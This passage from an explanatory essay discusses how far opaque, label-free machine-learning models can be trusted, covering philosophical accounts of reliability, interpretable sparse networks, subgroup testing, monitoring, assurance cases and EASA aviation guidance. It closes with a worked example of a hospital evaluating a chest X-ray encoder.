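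Durán and Formanek reject that condition. They adapt reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In the philosopher Alvin Goldman's example, a good cup from a reliable espresso machine makes it likely that the next cup will be good too, whereas an unreliable machine makes a good cup only by luck. Under Durán and Formanek's version, computational reliabilism, researchers can justifiably believe a simulation's results if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time.

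Durán and Formanek require evidence that a process is reliable, which standard reliabilism does not. They name four sources of evidence: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successes and failures, and expert judgment, which they consider rather weak by itself. These sources are less useful for an unsupervised encoder than for a simulation. Verification checks that a program correctly solves its underlying equations, but there are no equations for what Deep Patient's 500 numbers should be. Robustness analysis checks whether differently built models agree, but such models can share a flaw. All 20 pathology encoders that Kömen and colleagues tested were sensitive to which hospital the data came from. Validation against real outcomes works better, though only for one task at a time.

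A model's good record justifies trusting it only on similar cases, and opacity makes it hard to know which cases are similar. For example, a hospital that knew only the overall accuracy of the COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP would have trusted it too much on scans from one source. Someone had to learn something about what the model relied on to know that the source mattered.

Durán and Formanek also admit that any method used to establish reliability must itself be reliable, and that they cannot say where this chain ends. In practice, a hospital can often end it with a better test, such as a CT scan to check what an X-ray model predicted.

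*Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) applies the theory to medicine, and Durán has since extended it from simulations to algorithms in general. Koskinen is more critical in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*. Scientists constantly rely on work they can't check, which is reasonable when a colleague understands that work and can answer for it. If part of the work comes from an opaque model, there may be no such colleague. This is a loss, although someone can still take responsibility for how the team tested the model.

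Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that a model's complexity matters less than the evidence linking it to the thing it represents. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to skin cancer, so an opaque melanoma classifier can add to their understanding. A model that guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs lacks comparable scientific support, and would teach us little even if it were simple.

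Sullivan's argument is about understanding the world, not deciding when to rely on a prediction. It helps engineers decide what evidence to collect, but evidence that moles can reveal cancer doesn't show that a particular model bases its predictions on the mole. Winkler and colleagues found in 2019 that the ink marks surgeons draw near suspicious moles raised a commercial classifier's melanoma scores.

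Opacity matters least when people can check the result without the model. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) describes mathematicians who suspected a connection between the geometry of knots and an algebraic property called the signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric properties, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They then measured which properties most affected its performance. Three stood out and suggested a conjecture, which the mathematicians corrected and then proved. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so checking it doesn't require understanding how the network worked.

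The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reasons similarly about software tools. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

Duede thinks opacity is a problem when a model's output is itself the finding or the basis for a high-stakes decision. He argues that accuracy on held-out data usually falls short of what scientific disciplines require. Durán disagrees with him on this. In medicine, Dudley's comparison with drugs supports Durán, because a good trial can justify a policy of using a model that nobody understands. But the trial can't show a doctor whether her patient is an exception, and an explanation sometimes could.

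Cynthia Rudin argues against using opaque models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). An explanation that matches a model's behavior in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and users can't tell which cases those are. She also denies that interpretable models are generally less accurate. She and her colleagues found that a few rules about age, sex and number of prior offenses predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that some US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend.

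Her argument is most convincing when each input has a name and a meaning, as in a court record, and less convincing for X-rays, where no single pixel means much. Deep Patient is in between. Its inputs have names, but there are 41,072 of them. Removing its encoder would have made the predictions clearly worse, and the random forests trained on the raw inputs were hardly readable either.

### Simpler models and readable networks

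An engineer can test Rudin's claim on a particular problem by building a simple model first and measuring how much accuracy an opaque one adds. If the gain is only one percentage point, the simple model is often the better choice. A readable model lets people notice a suspicious rule, such as a large weight on "has a chest drain". They may still overlook problems, since even the simple D2Neighbors had a flaw that was easy to miss.

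Researchers are also trying to make networks readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a team at OpenAI trained language models while forcing most of their weights to be zero. For each of several simple tasks, the team then removed as much of the network as they could without losing its ability to do the task. The remaining part, called a circuit, was on average about 16 times smaller than the circuit in an ordinary (dense) model with a similar training loss. When they deleted only the circuit, the model did much worse at the task, which showed that it had been using that circuit.

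These models learn by predicting the next token, so the result shows that training without labels can produce more readable networks. This is probably partly because the zeros remove much of the freedom in choosing coordinates, as they do in a sparse autoencoder.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looked for an explanation of each weight separately. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had one, but this was not true of Pythia-70M, a dense model.

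So far this works for small models and simple behaviors, and a sparse model needs far more computing power than an equally capable dense one. The OpenAI team also trained sparse models together with "bridges", which convert a dense model's internal activity into the sparse model's format and back. This could help explain existing models, but only to the extent that the two models work in the same way.

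Another design, the concept bottleneck, makes a network predict named concepts, such as "fluid in the lung", before it gives a diagnosis. Doctors can then read and correct these predictions. But someone has to label every concept in the training data, which loses the main advantage of unsupervised learning, that it doesn't need labels.

### Tests by subgroup and under altered conditions

A model's average performance can hide a group of patients for whom it works badly. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues showed this in 2020 with a model that detected collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, which is visible on later scans. The model's ranking score (0.5 is guessing) was 0.94 for patients who had a drain and 0.77 for those who didn't. The model therefore did worse on untreated patients, who most needed to be diagnosed.

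Testing a model on each subgroup takes many labels. To measure an error rate of about 10% to within three percentage points, an engineer needs about 384 labeled scans per subgroup. Four X-ray machines, two sexes and three age groups make 24 combinations, which would take about 9,200 scans to test. Most hospitals will have to limit testing to the groups that matter most.

These tests also miss any group that nobody thought of. Engineers can look for such groups by clustering scans by their encoder representations and checking which clusters have many errors. This might have revealed the drains without anyone labeling them. Clustering won't find a group that the encoder fails to distinguish from other patients.

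Engineers can get more direct evidence about what a model uses by altering its inputs, as Kauffmann and colleagues did with their truck photographs. For example, engineers can cover printed text, change the contrast or resize images. If the model still performs well, they know only that it can handle those changes.

### Records and fixed versions

Three kinds of record can give later users information they would otherwise have to guess. A datasheet describes a data set, including who collected it, how, and what it leaves out. A model card describes a model's intended use and test results, ideally broken down by group. A bill of materials lists a system's components, such as its base model, data sets and software, with their versions. A bill of materials for Composer 2 would have shown users that it was a version of Kimi K2.5.

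Such records reduce the opacity that arises when other people do not disclose what they know, though a wrong entry may be worse than a missing one. They are most useful after someone discovers a problem, because every company with a good bill of materials can quickly check whether it is affected.

Engineers can prevent unexpected changes by pinning a model, which means using one exact version, along with its known flaws, until they decide to replace it. They also need to pin the code that prepares the inputs, since changing only how photographs were shrunk made D2Neighbors miss many more defects. A company that uses a model over the internet can pin it only while the provider keeps the old version running.

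Before replacing a pinned version, engineers can run a regression test, which compares the old and new versions on a fixed set of cases. If an update breaks 1% of cases, a random set of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. If it breaks only one case in 10,000, the chance is 3%. A good set therefore also includes rare and dangerous cases chosen on purpose, and past failures.

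For an encoder, the test should compare what users depend on, such as search results or a classifier's decisions, and not the embeddings themselves.

### Monitoring and fallback

Tests before release can't cover conditions that arise later, so engineers also monitor models in use. The best evidence is how often the model is right, but engineers may not learn the right answer until weeks later, if ever. Gradual changes are also hard to detect in small samples. If an error rate rises from 5% to 8%, a monthly check of 100 cases will find about eight errors instead of five, which could easily be chance. A check of 1,000 cases will find about 80 instead of 50, which is unlikely to be chance.

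Engineers can detect some problems sooner by monitoring the inputs, which requires no labels. They might compare this week's embeddings with last month's and raise an alarm if the average has moved. A new scanner would probably set off this alarm, whether or not it affected accuracy. But the alarm would not go off if the embeddings did not capture the relevant change, or if the scans looked the same but the disease behind them had changed.

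A fallback takes over when monitoring detects a problem or the model receives an unfamiliar input. It might be a person, a simpler program or an older version. EASA includes this kind of protection in its guidance because developers may not always be able to open the "black box" enough to meet every other requirement.

A fallback doesn't help when the model is confidently wrong about an input that looks normal, since nothing triggers it. A fallback also shouldn't share the main model's weaknesses, so a second classifier on the same encoder is a poor choice. People are a more independent fallback, but they can lose skills they seldom use. EASA therefore wants developers to assess that risk and plan training for it.

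### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use, with evidence for each step. When the claim is about safety, people usually call it a safety case. The argument starts with a main claim and breaks it down into smaller claims that tests or records can support. A hospital might claim that using a classifier to sort chest X-rays doesn't delay anyone's treatment.

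| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier finds untreated collapsed lungs on every machine | Labeled tests for each machine | The hospital buys a new machine |
| Staff will notice if accuracy falls | Monthly comparison with radiologists' reports | Too few scans to show a change |
| Doctors still read a missed scan in time | Records of waiting times | A backlog at night |

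None of these claims describes how the encoder works, so an assurance case can support using an opaque model if the surrounding system limits the harm from its mistakes. The argument also shows which facts about the model matter, so engineers can focus their explanation tools on those.

The weakness of assurance cases is that their authors usually want to reach a favorable conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The official review, by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that 30 years of successful flying meant the aircraft was safe. Reliabilists risk the same mistake, because a long record is weak evidence about a rare failure and can discourage people from looking for one.

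### Aviation guidance on learning without labels

Airliner software normally has to satisfy written requirements, and engineers trace each part of the code back to one of them, but they can't do this with a learned model. In a March 2024 concept paper (Issue 02), EASA proposed "learning assurance" instead. Developers define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and test how well the model handles new data and disturbances.

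The paper covers supervised learning in depth and sets out initial objectives for unsupervised learning. Aviation engineers grade components from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. The table compares the main requirements.

| | Trained with labels | Trained without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Data that need labels | Training, validation and test data | Test data only |
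| Limits on bias and variance | Yes | No |
| Evidence that training is reproducible | Yes | No direct equivalent |
| Analysis of the training algorithm's stability | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on how much worse the model does on new data | Yes | Yes, but harder to provide |
| Most critical grade accepted at first | C | D |

Even for unsupervised models, most of the evidence about performance comes from labeled test data. This is reasonable, but the guidance therefore mainly covers properties that somebody has labeled. The reproducibility requirement seems to be missing where it would be most useful, since the random seed can strongly affect how readable an unsupervised model becomes. EASA partly fills this gap by suggesting that the stability analysis consider random starting weights.

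The limits on performance with new data are called generalization bounds. A classic bound, which EASA cites, says that with probability 1 − δ the gap between the errors in training and in use is less than

√[(d log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of training examples and d measures the model's complexity. With 100 million examples, a complexity of one million and δ = 0.05, the gap could still be as large as 23 percentage points. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large neural networks.

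Developers can get a much tighter bound from a large labeled test set. A standard inequality implies that the error rate on 10,000 random test cases is within 1.4 percentage points of the true rate with 95% probability, however complex the model is. This holds only for the task that the labels describe, and only if conditions in use match those of the test. Developers could also bound an autoencoder's reconstruction error without labels, but that bound would not be useful to a pilot.

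EASA also suggests labelling the data, training a supervised model that mirrors the unsupervised one, and using it for some of the evidence. If the two models agree on 98% of cases and the supervised model is wrong on 3%, the unsupervised model's error rate must be between 1% and 5%. That range may be too wide for a critical system.

EASA's guidance is hard to apply to many encoders. Its section on transfer learning, in which engineers adapt a trained model to a new task, describes only supervised learning, so it is unclear how strictly EASA would treat a classifier trained with labels on top of an encoder trained without them. Developers who buy a ready-made model must also analyze its unused functions and prepare to deactivate them, but nobody can list the functions of an encoder that outputs 500 numbers with no known meanings.

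Defining the operating conditions is also harder without labels. EASA expects it to take more trial and error. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) says developers get no further guidance on these definitions, and it proposes its own method.

None of this is binding yet. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover both supervised and unsupervised learning, and a further proposal would apply them to particular areas of aviation. Britain's regulator, the CAA, also builds on EASA's approach in its *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, because existing rules for small aircraft do not adequately cover machine learning.

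The latest version of the concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, came out in June 2026. EASA (2026) says it adds reinforcement learning, systems that reason from explicit rules, and automation that works without a human present. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay about the concept paper's opening chapters, reports that it also allows ready-made models, including language models, but strictly limits how critical their tasks may be.

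The questions EASA suggests regulators ask still include how developers labeled their data. An encoder like SimCLR learns without labels, so regulators could instead ask which differences between images the developers trained it to ignore.

### A hospital adopts an X-ray encoder

Suppose a hospital takes 400 chest X-rays a day at two sites, and about eight of them show a collapsed lung. It wants software that moves those scans to the front of the radiologists' queue. A company offers an encoder that it trained without labels on a million X-rays from elsewhere. The hospital would use its own labeled scans to train a linear classifier on the encoder's representations. Radiologists would still read every scan.

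Before buying the encoder, the hospital asks the company which hospitals and machines the training scans came from, and whether the encoder was built from another model. If that model was CLIP, an obvious check is whether text printed on the scans affects the encoder's output. The hospital also asks how the company tested for memorized patient data and whether it used differential privacy. The contract should let the hospital run the encoder on its own computers and keep an old version for at least a year, and should require the company to warn it about flaws that other customers find. Access to the weights would also let the hospital use methods such as BiLRP.

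The hospital then applies de Jong and colleagues' neighbor test to 2,000 of its own scans to see whether similarity depends more on the diagnosis or on the machine. If the machine matters more, the hospital has a reason to look at other encoders. It also compares the encoder with the software it already has, because a small improvement may not justify the extra work.

Before the classifier is put into use, engineers train it and then test it on later scans from different patients. Suppose the test includes 300 collapsed lungs, and the classifier finds 250 of them, or 83%. A radiologist then separates out the patients who already had a drain.

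| | Collapsed lungs | Found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 200 | 190 | 95% |
| Without a drain | 100 | 60 | 60% |

The classifier is much worse on the patients the hospital wants it for. The engineers could retrain it without the scans that show drains. If it still finds only 60%, the encoder may represent the drain much more clearly than the lung, and a different classifier won't fix that.

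Suppose the new classifier finds 90% of untreated cases and wrongly flags 5% of other scans. If all eight daily cases are untreated, it will find about seven and raise about 20 false alarms, which the radiologists can manage. The engineers also cover the printed markings on some scans to see whether the scores change. Finally, the classifier runs for a month with its output hidden, so that the hospital can compare its scores with the radiologists' reports before the scores affect a patient.

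A year later, the company releases a new encoder. Its coordinates may not mean the same things as the old encoder's, so the engineers train a new classifier for it and compare the old and new systems on a fixed set of 1,000 scans.

| | New system right | New system wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old system right | 930 | 15 |
| Old system wrong | 35 | 20 |

Accuracy has risen from 94.5% to 96.5%, but the new version makes 15 errors that the old one didn't. A radiologist finds that 11 of them come from a portable machine in intensive care, which produced only 60 of the 1,000 scans. The hospital could install the new version everywhere else and keep the old one for that machine until the company or the hospital's own engineers find the cause. The hospital also tells the radiologists what changed.

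Suppose a patient with a collapsed lung waits six hours because the classifier put her scan near the end of the queue. The hospital sends all scans from the same machine back to the ordinary queue while it investigates. It should already have stored her original scan, its score, and the versions of the encoder, the classifier and the image-processing software.

The engineers run the stored scan through the same versions again. If the score differs from the recorded one, something has probably gone wrong outside the model, such as a damaged file or an unrecorded change in settings. If the score is the same, they cover different parts of the image to see which ones affect the score. If covering the wires of a heart monitor raises it sharply, that is good evidence that the wires affected this prediction, but the engineers would need more scans to know how often this happens.

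They then look for other patients at risk. Searching for scans with similar representations is fast, but the encoder may have placed similar patients far apart for the same reason it failed on this one. So they also search the ordinary records for patients with heart monitors and ask a radiologist to check those scans. They add the missed scan and others like it to the fixed test set, because a new classifier could get that one scan right without solving the problem. The hospital reports the failure to the company, because other hospitals may have built different tools on the same encoder.
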